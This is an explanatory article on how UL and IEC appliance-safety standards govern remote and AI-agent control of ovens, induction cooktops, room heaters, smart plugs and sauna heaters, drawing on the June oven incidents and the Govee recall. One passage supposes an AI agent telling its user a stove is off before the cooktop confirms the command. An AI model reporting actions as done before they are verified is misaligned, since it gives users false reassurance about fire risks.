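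By August 2019, three owners of June countertop ovens had reported that their ovens turned themselves on while they were asleep. The June pairs with an app and has a camera to identify the food inside, according to Slashdot's *Three Smart Ovens Turned On Overnight, Then Preheated To 400 Degrees*, which quotes the original story in The Verge.

Three owners' ovens came on overnight, but nobody reported a fire. One started at around 2:30 a.m. and broiled at 400°F (about 200°C) for at least four hours, according to Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night*. Another owner had roasted potatoes at about 5 p.m. and forgotten to take them out. His oven started at 1:20 a.m. and baked at 425°F for four hours and 32 minutes, according to The Verge's text, reposted by CodeProject. The potatoes burned to a crisp, and he wrote that without them he might not have realized the oven had been on. The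 third owner woke at 6:30 a.m. to a phone notification that her oven had finished preheating.

The company blamed user error. Its chief executive, Matt Van Horn, told The Verge that a few customers had started preheating their ovens by accident, for example by tapping something while browsing recipes in the app, Futurism reported. In one case the company pointed to the oven's connection with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, according to Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize*. SlashGear's *June Smart Ovens Reportedly Preheats Overnight On Its Own* reported that all three owners denied turning the oven on. These articles largely repeat The Verge's reporting on a handful of owners, and none describes an independent examination of the ovens, so the cause remains uncertain.

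If Van Horn was right, a stray tap could heat an oven while everyone in the house was asleep. Either version of the old UL 858 rule would probably have prevented that. A required button press at the oven would have stopped the 2:30 a.m. start, because nobody was there to press it. The man with the potatoes had opened the door to put them in, so a door check would have cancelled any earlier permission, and he would have had to set the oven to remote again with the potatoes inside. The 2017 text would have prevented none of these starts if the owners had ever enabled remote operation. If the cause was a fault in the oven's own electronics, none of these rules might have helped, because the fault might bypass the remote setting.

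UL 858 probably didn't apply to the June, which is a countertop oven. Toaster ovens come under UL 1026. UL's summary of that standard, *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*, says the standard also addresses control from a phone or computer, but doesn't give the conditions.

SlashGear reported that two of the three ovens had no food in them, so the June oven could evidently start heating without its camera recognizing a meal. A camera check could in principle do better than a door switch because it would examine the contents when the command arrived. It could catch the plastic tray in July even if nobody had touched the door since the month before. But it could miss a clear plastic lid, so it would work better alongside a door check than in place of one.

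An accidental tap resembles a mistaken command from an AI agent. Both can arrive through the owner's account with valid credentials, even though no one decided that the oven should be hot. June's remedy was a software update. The Ambient's *We didn't start the fire, says company* reported that the update was due the following month and would disable remote preheating entirely.

### Self-cleaning and changes during cooking

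SA3.4 is stricter about self-cleaning. The IEC defines a pyrolytic self-cleaning oven as one that removes cooking deposits by heating itself to more than 350°C, well above normal cooking temperatures. Under SA3.4, a phone may start this cycle only if someone has selected both the self-clean mode and the remote mode at the oven. The door must also lock before a remote start is possible.

The lock solves the problem of the old permission. Nobody can put a tray into a locked oven, and because nobody can cook in one either, people have little reason to leave the setting on for months. Someone could still select cleaning without noticing a tray already inside, so manuals tell people to empty the oven first. An agent could pick a time when electricity is cheap, but it couldn't decide by itself that the oven needed cleaning.

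SA3.4 is much less strict about an oven that is already running. It allows users to remotely cancel any unattended cooking mode or change one that is under way, with no limit on the size of the change. GE's oven likewise accepts changes from a phone even when its Remote Enable light is off.

That could be dangerous even if the oven never starts unexpectedly. Suppose someone sets an oven to 40°C by hand and leaves bread dough to rise in it under plastic wrap. An agent reads in the recipe that the oven should be at 220°C and raises the temperature. The person chose to turn the oven on, but only at a temperature that was safe for the plastic. SA3.4 presents its items as conditions for remote operation, so a laboratory might insist on the manual setting before allowing such a change, but the item on changes doesn't mention that setting.

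### Remote updates to safety software

SA3.4 also allows users to upload a manufacturer's cooking programs remotely, but not to reprogram any protective function. In April 2025, UL added a separate section, SA3A, for manufacturers' updates to safety software. Ovens with existing certificates have until August 6, 2028, to comply, according to Intertek's 2025 notice.

SA3A applies if the manufacturer declares that the oven contains Class B software, the kind that prevents unsafe operation, and can update it remotely. It applies even when the Class B software hasn't changed. If a manufacturer sends out a new recipe menu and installing it also rewrites the Class B software, that counts as an update, presumably because a copying error could be as dangerous as a programming error.

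The user must authorize such updates in advance, but only once. UL suggests in a note that this could happen when the customer registers the oven or downloads its app. Someone who taps through a setup screen in 2028 may therefore have agreed to a change made to the oven's safety software in 2035. Annex U of the IEC standard requires slightly more, because the person responsible must either approve each installation or switch on automatic updates. An advantage of UL's approach is that a repair can reach ovens whose owners ignore notifications. If June's explanation was correct, its customers were better off with the update.

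All the oven's loads must be off during the update, so a manufacturer can't replace the software while the oven is cooking. The software that enforces this need only be Class A, which doesn't have to detect faults in the processor and memory it runs on. That seems lenient for software that keeps a partly updated oven from heating. To check compliance, the laboratory updates the oven remotely and then tests whether the protective functions still work.

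SA3A may not cover the remote setting itself. If a manufacturer classes the door check as an ordinary operating function, an update that changes only that function doesn't change Class B software, so SA3A doesn't apply. An oven that used to cancel its permission to run remotely whenever the door opened could then keep it indefinitely after an overnight update. The manufacturer might need a new certification decision, and clause 87.16 would require the storage warning, but the owner would still have the printed manual that came with the oven.

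## Cooktops and the ban on remote starting

UL 858 lets a phone start an oven but not a cooktop. Clause SA3.2(d) bans remote operation of attended modes, meaning ways of cooking that someone should be watching, and gives cooktop cooking as its example. In April 2022, UL made an exception for induction cooktops that sense the temperature of the pan or food. Under this exception, a phone or an AI agent can change a burner's temperature, but only after someone has switched the burner on by hand.

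### Why an open pan is different

An oven encloses a fire in a steel box, so if the door stays shut, the fire has little air and will often go out once the heat is off. A pan on a cooktop is open to the air, often beneath wooden cabinets. Many cooking oils start to smoke at around 200°C and catch fire without a spark somewhere near 400°C. Throwing water on the pan spreads the burning oil. The manual for IKEA's Lagan hob tells owners to switch the hob off and then cover the flame with a lid or a fire blanket, but an app could only switch the hob off.

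Cooking accounted for an estimated 48 percent of home structure fires in the United States and 16 percent of home fire deaths from 2020 to 2024, according to National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) averages reported in The Paper's *December is a leading month for U.S. home fires* (2025). Unattended equipment was a factor in 25 percent of the cooking fires but 43 percent of the resulting deaths. Unattended cooking fires therefore caused more than twice as many deaths per fire as other cooking fires, perhaps because they had longer to grow before anyone noticed.

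*Home Cooking Fires* (Hall and McGree, 2023), an earlier NFPA report, estimates that there were 158,400 reported cooking fires and 470 deaths a year between 2017 and 2021. Not all of these fires began on a cooktop. *Did You Know…*, an undated fact sheet from North Carolina's state fire marshal (NC OSFM), attributes 51 percent of home cooking fires to ranges or cooktops and says that 66 percent of cooking fires begin when food or other cooking materials ignite.

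UL classifies broiling with the oven door open as attended and broiling with it closed as unattended, so the same oven can have both attended and unattended modes. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2018) reproduces the wording of this rule, SA3.4.

The ban applies whether or not anyone is watching the cooktop. A cook standing at the stove could not start a burner with a phone, but a cook who turned one on by hand and then went out to the garden would not violate the standard. A laboratory can test whether a cooktop accepts remote commands, but not whether people stay in the kitchen.

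### The exception for induction

In closed-loop cooking, a sensor measures the temperature of the food or pan, and the cooktop adjusts its power to reach a target temperature. On an ordinary cooktop, a setting such as 7 out of 10 controls only the power, and the temperature depends on the pan and what is in it. Someone in another room can't tell how hot a setting of 7 will make a pan of oil. A target of 180°C is much easier to judge from a distance, provided the sensor works.

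UL had formed a task group on connected cooktops by July 2019, according to a CPSC meeting log (2019). UL published the exception, SA3.7, on April 18, 2022. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2023) reproduces the exception and gives manufacturers until April 2025 to update existing certificates, a year longer than Intertek had first allowed.

SA3.7 covers only induction cooktops, which use a magnetic field to heat the pan directly. The heating stops when the power stops, whereas an electric coil stays hot for some time. UL already required induction burners to check for a pan. Under clause 47.8, a burner must shut off when the pan has been removed for more than 30 seconds, and someone must reset it by hand after putting the pan back. In another test, the laboratory lays a small iron bar on the burner at its highest setting, and the bar's temperature may not rise by more than 35°C. A plastic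 tray left on an induction burner would therefore stay fairly cool, unlike the tray in the oven, but a pan with old oil in it would heat normally.

Someone must first set the cooktop by hand to accept remote operation. As with ovens, this setting can stay on indefinitely.

The more useful conditions apply to each burner. Someone at the appliance must switch the burner on in two steps, such as pushing a knob in and then turning it, which a cat walking across the controls is unlikely to do. It must also be impossible to operate a burner remotely while its own control is off. Together, these conditions require a person to be at the cooktop at the start of each cooking session, even if they enabled remote operation years ago.

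They also specify how long a burner stays off after a person turns it off, which the general IEC rule leaves open. If somebody turns the burner off because the oil is smoking, an agent can't turn it back on to finish the recipe. The burner stays off until a person repeats the two steps.

Once the burner is on, SA3.7 allows remote changes to the temperature, up to a maximum setting of 600°F (316°C). That limit is low enough to keep most oils from igniting by themselves, but much too high to prevent every dangerous mistake. If a recipe calls for oil at 356°F (180°C) and an agent sends "356" to a cooktop that works in Celsius, the limit rules out that setting. But if the recipe calls for 300°F (149°C) and the agent makes the same mistake, 300°C is within the limit and the oil will smoke badly.

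When a remote command has set the temperature, the cooktop must either display that temperature or light an indicator showing that someone is operating it remotely. The indicator alone is less helpful, because a person walking past couldn't tell whether the pan was heating to 180°C or 300°C.

SA3.7 does not require the person who switched the burner on to stay in the kitchen, and it sets no maximum running time. It also allows users to upload a manufacturer's cooking programs remotely. A cook could therefore switch on a burner and go upstairs, and an agent could then take the pan through a series of temperatures. UL still classes cooktop cooking as attended, although in this case the cooktop's controls are monitoring it.

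### What happens when the sensor is wrong

Section 47A, which UL added in the same revision, covers those controls and distinguishes regulating the temperature from limiting it. The function that holds the oil at 180°C is an operating control with Class A software. The function that prevents overheating is a protective control with Class B software, so remote commands must not interfere with it.

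Some of these systems rely on a sensor outside the cooktop, such as one built into a pan. This creates a new way to start a fire. If someone puts the sensing pan on the left burner and an ordinary pan of oil on the right one, then switches on the right burner, the sensing pan stays cold and the cooktop keeps adding heat to the oil.

Clause 47A.3 sets a test for this mistake. With the cooktop at room temperature, the tester puts the sensing device somewhere other than the burner under test, places a standard plate on that burner and chooses the maximum temperature. The system must detect that it is getting no feedback and shut the burner down within 2 minutes.

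A rough calculation shows how much those 2 minutes matter. If a burner delivers power *P* to a pan for time *t*, the temperature rises by about

Δ*T* = *Pt* / (*m*₁*c*₁ + *m*₂*c*₂),

where *m*₁ and *c*₁ are the mass and specific heat of the oil, and *m*₂ and *c*₂ those of the pan. A burner putting 2 kilowatts into a pan supplies 240 kilojoules in 2 minutes. With 200 grams of oil in a steel pan weighing 1.5 kilograms, that raises the temperature by about 210°C, ignoring heat losses. Starting from 20°C, the oil would reach 230°C, which is hot enough to smoke but well short of ignition. Starting from 150°C, it would reach about 360°C, which is uncomfortably close.

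The 2-minute test starts cold, so it suits a sensor that was in the wrong place from the beginning. A harder case is a probe that slips out of hot oil halfway through frying, where protection depends on the limiting function. UL tests that function separately, with the laboratory trying to set cooking oil on fire.

### The oil ignition test

The ignition test began with electric coil burners. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM) proposed it, and CPSC staff strongly supported the proposal in *Comments on November 21, 2014 Preliminary Review Topic* (2015). The test is now in section 60A and covers coil and induction burners rated at 350 watts or more, whether or not they accept remote commands.

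UL revised the induction part in August 2023. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2024), the tester centers a cast-iron pan on the burner, sized to match the heating area, and runs the burner for 15 minutes. Coil burners run for 30 minutes. Intertek doesn't explain the difference, but induction usually heats a pan faster, so the test should reveal a dangerous burner sooner. If users can combine heating zones in several ways, the laboratory tests each combination. Cooktops with existing certificates had to meet the revised test by August 2, 2026.

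The revision exempts non-circular induction burners. SA3.7 separately requires a remotely operated burner's limiting control to be suitable under section 60A, and it is unclear from Intertek's notices whether the exemption also applies to this requirement. If it does, the gap would be odd, because large rectangular cooking zones are a selling point of expensive induction cooktops, which are also the most likely to have an app.

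For remote closed-loop cooking, the laboratory has to test the parts that would prevent a fire. If the limiting device is inside the cooktop, the laboratory uses the standard cast-iron pan. If the device is built into a special pan, the laboratory tests that pan on the most powerful burner no wider than the pan's base, or on a wider burner if the pan may be used there and would draw more power. If the device is something like a thermal camera, the laboratory installs it according to its instructions and uses the cast-iron pan.

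Temperature probes for cooking in liquids other than oil, such as a water bath for sous vide, don't need this test. Their instructions must warn people not to use a flammable liquid, not to run the burner without liquid, and to check the liquid level from time to time. These warnings depend on whoever chooses the temperature having read them and being able to see the pan. An agent that reads 60°C from a probe may be unable to tell whether the probe is in water or oil, and its recipe may not mention the restriction.

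### Turning a cooktop off from a distance

Read literally, SA3.2(d) would stop a phone from turning a cooktop off as well as on. UL must have seen the problem, because the 2022 revision added another exception, SA3.8, which permits turning a cooktop off remotely. Unlike SA3.7, it isn't limited to induction cooktops, and it doesn't require anyone to have enabled remote operation beforehand. Matter, a common protocol for smart-home devices, has an off-only setting that serves a similar purpose.

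Someone who wrongly believes a burner is off may leave the house, so SA3.8 requires the appliance to confirm to the "remote source" that it has received and carried out the command. The turn-off function must also meet UL's requirements for the operation and reliability of controls. Otherwise, a cook might come to depend on an app's "off" button that was less reliable than the knob.

The confirmation goes to whatever sent the command, which could be a server or an agent. If an agent tells its user that the stove is off as soon as it sends the command, the user gets the false reassurance that SA3.8 is supposed to prevent, even though the cooktop complies. The confirmation also shows only that the burner is off. Oil that was close to igniting stays dangerously hot for a while, and a pan that is already burning still needs a lid.

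According to a meeting log from the CPSC (2021), the committee for North American gas ranges asked a task force in 2021 to propose a different rule, which would no longer prohibit remote operation of a gas cooktop, "except turning on and turning off". Users could then turn a flame down by phone but not put it out. The committee also asked AHAM to propose rules on remote operation for a later revision, so this was not necessarily its final position.

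### The IEC's version

The IEC's rules for closed-loop cooking are in the 2024 edition of Part 2-6, and CENELEC's draft includes the definitions. An automatic regulation system uses wired or wireless sensors to control cooking and maintain a target temperature, time or power level. A remote automatic regulation system is one that someone can start or modify by remote communication.

That definition is broader than UL's exception. It includes systems that maintain a power level, from which a cook can judge much less about how hot the oil will get. It also includes systems that a remote command can start, whereas UL requires a start by hand. But the definition doesn't by itself permit any of these systems. The IEC lists new requirements for them on induction hobs in the clauses on instructions, abnormal operation, stop switches and data from public networks. Only the paid standard shows whether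 a remote start is allowed and on what terms.

Annex AA gives guidance on applying remote operation to induction hobs. It is one page with one figure, and it is informative, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without following it.

Note 102 to the definition of remote operation is more important. It excludes remote changes that someone must confirm by hand at the hob. For example, an app can send "180°C" to the hob, which displays the request but does not change the setting until a person presses a button. The rules on public networks may still apply because the hob receives remote communication, but the IEC treats the change itself as the act of the person at the hob.

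Under another note, communication between a wireless sensor and the hob does not count as communication through a public network if the sensor uses a short-range link and communicates only with the hob. Part 1 treats home Wi-Fi as public, although a Bluetooth probe's signals can also leave the house. The committee presumably thought that a short-range link to a single hob posed little risk. However, a false reading from the probe could do as much harm as a false command from a phone.

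For other hobs, the main restriction in Europe is a sentence in the manual. One IKEA hob, according to its manual, is not intended for use with an external timer or a separate remote-control system. This restriction is aimed at equipment added to the hob, such as a remote switch in its power supply. It does not physically prevent remote starting. If an old hob's knob is set to high and an agent restores the power through such a switch, the hob heats up.

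Bosch's manual for one of its induction hobs has a similar warning, but allows devices covered by EN 50615 to switch the hob off. iTeh Standards' *EN 50615:2015* (2015) describes this as the European standard for devices that prevent or suppress fires on hobs. CENELEC's draft amendment would add the same exception to the instructions that Part 2-6 requires. Both the Americans and the Europeans first wrote a restriction broad enough to prevent turning a cooktop off, and then had to allow for it.

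### Raising the oil from 150°C to 180°C

Suppose a cook is heating oil for fritters on an induction hob while an AI agent follows the recipe. The recipe has reached 150°C, and the agent sends the next target, 180°C.

A temperature of 180°C is ordinary for a hob. To test an induction hob in normal operation under Part 2-6, a laboratory heats cooking oil to 180°C and keeps it there. The test uses 1.5 liters of oil for a burner about 18 centimeters across. At 2 kilowatts, that oil would go from 150°C to 180°C in roughly a minute, so a cook has little time to notice a mistake.

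Under UL 858, the agent's command counts as a change to a cooking mode already under way, so the hob may act on it at once. The cook must have enabled remote operation at some point and switched on this burner by hand. The hob must show the new target or light its remote indicator, but nobody has to approve the change, so the oil heats to 180°C even if the cook has gone to answer the door.

If the hob requires the cook to confirm the new temperature, Note 102 applies and the IEC does not treat the change as remote operation. If the hob raises the temperature without confirmation, the change is remote operation, and the hob has to meet Part 1's four rules for remote operation, along with whatever the 2024 edition adds for remote automatic regulation systems.

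| Situation | UL 858 | IEC 60335-2-6:2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The burner is on and the hob acts on the agent's command at once | Allowed, if the hob meets SA3.7 | Remote operation, subject to Part 1 and the new requirements |
| The burner is on and the cook confirms the change at the hob | Allowed, though UL doesn't require the confirmation | Not remote operation |
| The burner is off | The hob must refuse | Remote operation, unless someone confirms at the hob |
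| The cook has left a separate pan sensor on the wrong burner | The burner must shut down within 2 minutes in the test | The new requirements on abnormal operation may cover it |

Just before the heat rises, a cooktop that waits for confirmation protects the cook better than UL's manual-start rule does. Starting the cooktop by hand shows only that someone was in the kitchen when the oil was cold, perhaps half an hour earlier. With confirmation, someone is there just before the oil gets hotter and has a chance to notice that the pan is too full or that a child is reaching for the handle.

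But confirming every temperature change would take eight presses in a recipe with eight such steps, and a cook who has approved seven sensible changes may not read the eighth. Customers who bought a hob to follow recipes for them may also not want to keep pressing a button. The IEC doesn't require manufacturers to ask for confirmation, since a hob that meets the rules for remote operation can change the temperature by itself.

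## Room heaters and sauna heaters

Unlike a hob that waits for someone to press a button, a heater that warms a bedroom before its owner gets home runs with nobody beside it, and a towel touching it can catch fire even when the heater is working normally. Under the international standards, most heaters with glowing elements may not switch themselves on from cold, but a sauna heater may start by remote command if it has a suitable safeguard, such as a switch on the sauna door. UL 1278, the US standard for portable heaters, has had a supplement on connected models since 2017.

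### What can change after the last look

Since the owner last looked at a portable heater, a child may have pushed it against a bed, a dog may have knocked it over, or a shirt may have fallen onto it from a chair. Unlike an oven, the heater has no door with a switch that could detect the change.

Fixed heaters are easier to operate safely from a distance than portable ones. CPSC describes them as generally hard-wired, with a thermal limiter to detect overheating and often a warning lamp. An installer chooses the position once, so the heater can't be knocked over, but someone can still hang a curtain in front of it. According to Intertek, Canada requires the manufacturer to mark on the heater any minimum distances it needs from nearby surfaces.

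IEC 60335-2-30, the IEC's Part 2 for room heaters, includes tests for some of these accidents. Nemko's *Test Report IEC 60335-2-30* (2011), a Norwegian laboratory's report on a lamp heater, summarizes the requirements clause by clause. A portable heater must stay upright on a 15° slope, and also when the tester applies a force of 5 newtons (about the weight of half a liter of water) to its top. A harder push could still knock the heater over, so the tester also lays it on its side, running, on soft wood covered with two layers of cotton gauze. Neither the gauze nor the wood may smolder or ignite.

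The tests for covered heaters vary by type:

| Heater | Test with something over or against it | May it switch itself on? |
|---|---|---|
| Convector or oil-filled radiator | Felt strips over the heater may get no more than 150°C hotter than the room | Yes |
| Portable fan heater | Paper over the air inlets for 4 hours; hot air blowing at a wall, which may get no more than 150°C hotter | Yes |
| Heater with visibly glowing elements | Flannelette touching the guard must not smolder or ignite within 10 seconds | Only if an element is already glowing |
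| Heater mounted at least 1.8 meters up | No felt test, unless it is for a wardrobe | Yes |

In a room at 20°C, the standard allows the felt to reach 195°C during the first hour and 170°C after that. These temperatures would scorch some fabrics, but cotton normally ignites only at higher ones. A radiator that passes the test can therefore be covered with a towel for an afternoon without starting a fire.

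The flannelette test gives much less protection. Ten seconds may be long enough for someone in the room to pull a curtain away from a glowing heater, but it does not help if the house is empty.

### Heaters that may not switch themselves on

Clause 22.108 addresses this weakness. A heater with visibly glowing elements must not contain a thermostat, timer or similar device that switches the elements on automatically, unless at least one element is already glowing. The exception probably exists because people can see that a partly lit heater is on, but may dry clothes on a dark one. Heaters mounted high up are exempt because it is hard to drape anything over them.

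This is one of the few rules that could distinguish an AI agent from a person using a phone. Arguably, nothing automatic happens when a person taps "on", while a schedule or an agent looks more like a "similar device". But the heater receives the same message in each case, so a laboratory could enforce the distinction only by rejecting any receiver that can turn on a cold element. The clause doesn't mention remote commands, and laboratories might read it differently.

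For other heaters, the restrictions come from Part 1's four rules for remote operation. Nemko's form labels the requirements that come from Part 2-30, and the remote-operation clauses have no such label. So the IEC added nothing to those clauses for room heaters, at least in the 2009 edition, although it later did for ovens.

A manufacturer might argue that a heater can run remotely without a hazard, which would exempt it from the manual setting. This argument is fairly good for an oil-filled radiator that has passed the felt test. It is weaker for a portable fan heater, because the laboratory covers its inlets with paper and points its outlet at a wall, but doesn't drape cloth over the whole heater.

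Countries have also made their own changes, which the IEC lists in its 2021 consolidated edition. Sweden requires glowing heaters to pass the felt test as well, except those mounted high up. Canada and the United States have different tests for abnormal operation. The United States also has a different version of clause 22.108 and doesn't require the words "Do not cover" on the heater.

### Connected heaters in the United States

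UL added Supplement SE, "Connected heaters", to UL 1278 on September 14, 2017. It covers heaters that respond to a wireless or remote control device. Intertek gave manufacturers until March 1, 2019 to bring existing certificates into compliance. Intertek's notice refers readers to the standard for the requirements, so the best free evidence of them comes from manufacturers.

Dyson interpreted the supplement as ruling out remote heating altogether. In the notice *Heating control in the App*, Stuart (2021), the company's community manager, tells American owners that they can't control heating from the app because of UL 1278 and should use the handheld remote. The restriction applies to heaters made after March 2019. Stuart also wrongly attributes UL 1278, a voluntary standard, to the US government.

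Unlike Dyson, Atomi Smart offers remote heating. Its *Smart Heaters* describes an app that turns a heater on and off, starts it after a countdown and runs it on a schedule. Supplement SE may allow remote starting under conditions that Atomi meets and Dyson chose not to meet. Alternatively, Atomi's heater may predate the supplement or not comply with it. Dyson's notice is therefore good evidence that the supplement restricts remote heating, but weak evidence of a complete ban.

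Two other parts of UL 1278 matter more for a heater that an agent controls. According to Intertek, the standard has required since 2016 that the control that cuts off an overheating heater be either a thermal link, which works once, or a switch that someone resets by hand. If the room is still cold, an agent can send "on" repeatedly, but the heater will stay off until someone attends to it in person. The IEC standard lets many heaters use cut-outs that reset themselves, so a covered heater in Europe may cool down and start heating again.

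The other part is the tip-over switch. A May 2025 revision requires one on every movable heater rated below 208 volts, Intertek reports, though heaters with existing certificates have until December 12, 2028. The switch must keep all the heating elements off whenever the heater is out of its intended position, and no remote command may override it. But the heat may return as soon as someone sets the heater upright. If an agent sent a start command while the heater was lying on the floor, the heater might come on while someone was picking it up.

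A tip-over switch also can't detect that the heater is 10 centimeters from the curtains. According to *Evaluation of an Infrared Proximity Sensor*, an older report by CPSC staff, UL 1278 did not require heaters to detect nearby combustible material, and the internal limit control is less likely to trip when the overheating is outside the heater. The usual advice is to keep such material at least 3 feet away, which only someone in the room can check.

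A heater can also endanger people without igniting anything. If a room loses *H* watts for every degree that it is warmer than its surroundings, a heater of power *P* will eventually make it warmer by

Δ*T* = *P* / *H*.

A small closed bedroom might lose about 60 watts of heat for each degree Celsius it is warmer than the rest of the house. A 1,500-watt heater running continuously would then make it 25°C warmer, so it would reach 45°C if the rest of the house were at 20°C. That could kill a baby or a frail adult who can't get out. Lee (2019), a CPSC engineer, pointed out in *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths Associated with Electric Room/Space Heaters* that the American standard addressed ignition but not overheated rooms.

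The IEC deals with this danger partly through a warning for heaters without a room thermostat, reproduced in Intertek's *Test Report IEC 60335-2-30* (2019). Under the warning, these heaters should not be used in a small room with someone who can't leave unaided, unless there is constant supervision. An agent asked to keep the nursery warm may not know about the warning or whether the baby is in the room. A working thermostat would protect the baby much better than the warning does.

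### The Govee recall

On November 7, 2024, Govee, a Chinese brand of smart-home products, recalled about 512,500 smart heaters in the United States and 48,600 in Canada. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) lists six models, H7130 to H7135. The recall followed 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. That is about one report for every 5,000 heaters, although many owners who have a problem never report it.

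Testing found that the heaters did not comply with UL 1278, "posing an overheating and fire risk from wireless control features". CPSC didn't say which clause they failed or how the wireless features could cause overheating. The wireless circuit may have interfered with a protective control, or the app may have let people start the heater when Supplement SE did not allow it. CPSC didn't report how many of the 113 incidents began with a remote command, so the recall is stronger evidence about compliance than about what caused the fires.

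On the product page for one of its heaters, which may not be among the recalled models, Govee promotes remote starting and suggests that customers turn the heater on by app "while you're away". The page also lists tip-over and overheating protection. Both are useful, but neither detects a blanket that has fallen near an upright heater.

Owners could also have software start the heater automatically. The Gadgeteer's *GoveeLife Smart Space Heater Lite review* describes how the H7135, a recalled model, works with IFTTT, a service that links devices through simple rules. An owner could set the heater to turn on based on the time and their phone's location. Once the rule was written, the heater would start without anyone deciding each time. An agent would differ mainly in choosing its own reasons for starting the heater.

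Govee sold the heaters through Amazon, TikTok Shop and its website and app from September 2021 to September 2024, years after Supplement SE took effect. CPSC told owners to unplug the heater, cut its cord and send in a photo for a refund. June, the oven maker, had announced a software update after its ovens turned on unexpectedly. Govee may have chosen a refund because the problem went beyond the app, or because nobody could rely on half a million owners to install an update.

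### Smart plugs

Dyson can remove heating from its app, but it can't stop someone from plugging an ordinary heater into a smart plug. A smart plug sits between the wall socket and the appliance, and switches the power on command. If someone has left the mechanical knob of an old fan heater on "high", the heater comes on when the plug does.

None of the rules for remote operation applies to this heater, because it has no remote function. A laboratory tests it as a simple appliance with a knob. The plug's own certification covers matters such as how much current it can carry, and doesn't depend on what its owner connects to it. (Current can be a problem in itself: a 1,500-watt heater on a 120-volt supply draws 12.5 amps, which is more than some smart plugs can carry.)

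The combination lacks most of what Part 1 requires:

- The knob left on "high" acts as permission to start remotely, but nobody may have meant it that way, and it never expires.
- No light on the heater warns people that it may come on.
- Nobody has to set a running time first. If the plug loses its connection after "on", the heater may run until its thermostat or cut-out opens.
- The heater's own control does take priority, because electricity has to pass through both switches. Turning the knob to "off" stops the heater whatever the plug is doing.

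Many newer heaters have electronic buttons and stay off when the power returns until someone presses one. In *Smart plug and Dyson fan heater will it work*, a post on Dyson's forum, Sudha complains that a smart plug supplies power to an old Dyson heater but doesn't start it, so someone still has to press a button on the remote. This happens to be safer than the behavior of cheap heaters with mechanical knobs, which a smart plug can start.

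IEC 60335-2-30 requires the instructions for glowing heaters, except those mounted high up, to tell owners not to use the heater with "a programmer, timer or any other device that switches the heater ...". A smart plug on a schedule clearly fits this description, and a plug controlled by an agent almost certainly does. The standard doesn't require this warning for other heaters, though manufacturers can print a similar one. When Intertek's Swedish laboratory tested two large fan heaters in 2019, it marked the instruction "not applicable".

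An agent may be unable to identify the device it is controlling as a heater, because a smart plug may give it only a name, such as "bedroom lamp". If someone replaces the lamp with a heater, an agent that turns on the lamp at dusk will turn on the heater instead. The plug could measure the power and report that the load has risen from 10 watts to 1,500, but by then the heater would already be hot.

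External switching makes sense for the lamp heater that Nemko tested. The heater has a plug but no switch, timer or thermostat, so it heats whenever it has power. Nemko classified it as a fixed appliance for unattended use. It hangs at least 1.8 meters above the floor, where a towel is unlikely to land on it.

### Sauna heaters and the door switch

A sauna heater is much more powerful than a room heater, has hot stones on top, and sits in a wooden room where people carry towels. Yet the IEC's sauna standard, IEC 60335-2-53, allows people to start one by phone, because a sauna, like an oven, is a closed space with a door.

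According to the manual for one door sensor, *Instructions for installation and use*, the European version of the standard requires a remotely started heater either to pass the combustion test in clause 19.101 or to be installed with another precaution, such as a safety switch-off or door monitoring. *Remote control requires a safety switch*, a customer guide from the Finnish manufacturer Harvia, states that remote control requires either a door switch or a sensor at the heater, and doesn't mention the combustion test.

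HUUM's *Smart sauna and remote start* explains the door logic of the company's UKU 4.2 controller in the most detail:

1. The owner checks that there is nothing on or near the heater and that nobody is inside, then closes the door.
2. At the control panel, the owner holds a button for about three seconds and answers "Yes" to a safety prompt. Three gray dots appear, and the heater stays off. If the owner chooses "No" or ignores the prompt, the app can't start the sauna.
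3. The controller keeps this "SAFE" status until someone opens the door or the power to its main module fails. A power cut probably cancels it because the controller can't tell whether anyone opened the door in the meantime.
4. While the status lasts, the app can start the heater at once or at a booked time. If someone stops the heater without opening the door, the app can start it again later.
5. Opening the door during a session cancels the status, so someone has to repeat the check before the next remote start.

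If the panel is inside the sauna, the owner confirms first, then leaves and shuts the door. Harvia allows 30 seconds for this.

If an agent schedules the sauna for seven o'clock and somebody opens the door at four to hang wet towels inside, opening the door cancels the heater's permission to start, and the heater won't start at seven. The agent can ask the family to check the room, but it can't do the check or confirm it. UL dropped a similar door check for ovens in 2017.

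Permission to start a sauna heater remotely doesn't lapse just because time has passed. Harvia tells owners they can still start the heater even seven days after activating remote control, as long as the door has stayed shut.

Manufacturers differ more on what happens when the door opens after heating starts. Helo, another sauna brand, uses short delays in the Roxx Premium.

| System | Door opens before heating starts | Door stays open during heating |
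|---|---|---|
| HUUM UKU 4.2 | Permission ends | Heating stops |
| Harvia door switch | Permission ends | Heating continues |
| Helo Roxx Premium | Permission ends after one minute | Heater switches off after five minutes |

According to the manual for one Harvia control panel, the door switch will not turn the heater off after a remote start, so somebody has to use the panel or the remote control. This is reasonable for bathers, who open the door to get in and can see the heater when they do. It is less safe if a child opens the door, throws in a towel and leaves.

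The door switch has other weaknesses. HUUM says the function does not inspect the room, so someone can answer "Yes" without looking. An owner can also disable the confirmation in the panel's settings, although the manual warns against this. A towel that was safely on a hook during the check can later fall onto the stones without anyone opening the door.

Harvia's SFE device is a closed electrical circuit that opens if something, such as a towel, drops onto the heater. It prevents the heater from starting while the object is there, and cuts the power immediately if the object falls during a session. Remote starting can then stay enabled permanently, which suits public saunas where people open the door all day. The device also suits an AI agent better than a door switch does, because it checks the heater when the command arrives instead of relying on someone's earlier inspection. It could still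 miss a towel that is close to the heater but not touching it.

HUUM's controller has further protections that work however the session began. A thermal fuse above the heater doesn't depend on the app. If that sensor doesn't register a rise of at least 40°C within an hour, the controller switches the heater off, since an open door or a badly placed sensor may be to blame. (With a second sensor at the bench, the requirement is 20°C.)

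### Timers, large heaters and the American standard

Manufacturers disagree about whether a timer counts as remote control. Harvia tells customers that delayed starting doesn't require a safety switch. *Installation and User Manual SAGA ELECTRO*, for a Helo control, requires a door switch on any sauna that can be started from outside or by timer. In Finland, a sauna heater with a programmable timer counts as remotely operated for clause 19.101, according to the IEC's list of national differences. The Finnish approach makes more sense, because a towel that falls on the heater after someone sets the timer is as dangerous as one that falls before a phone command.

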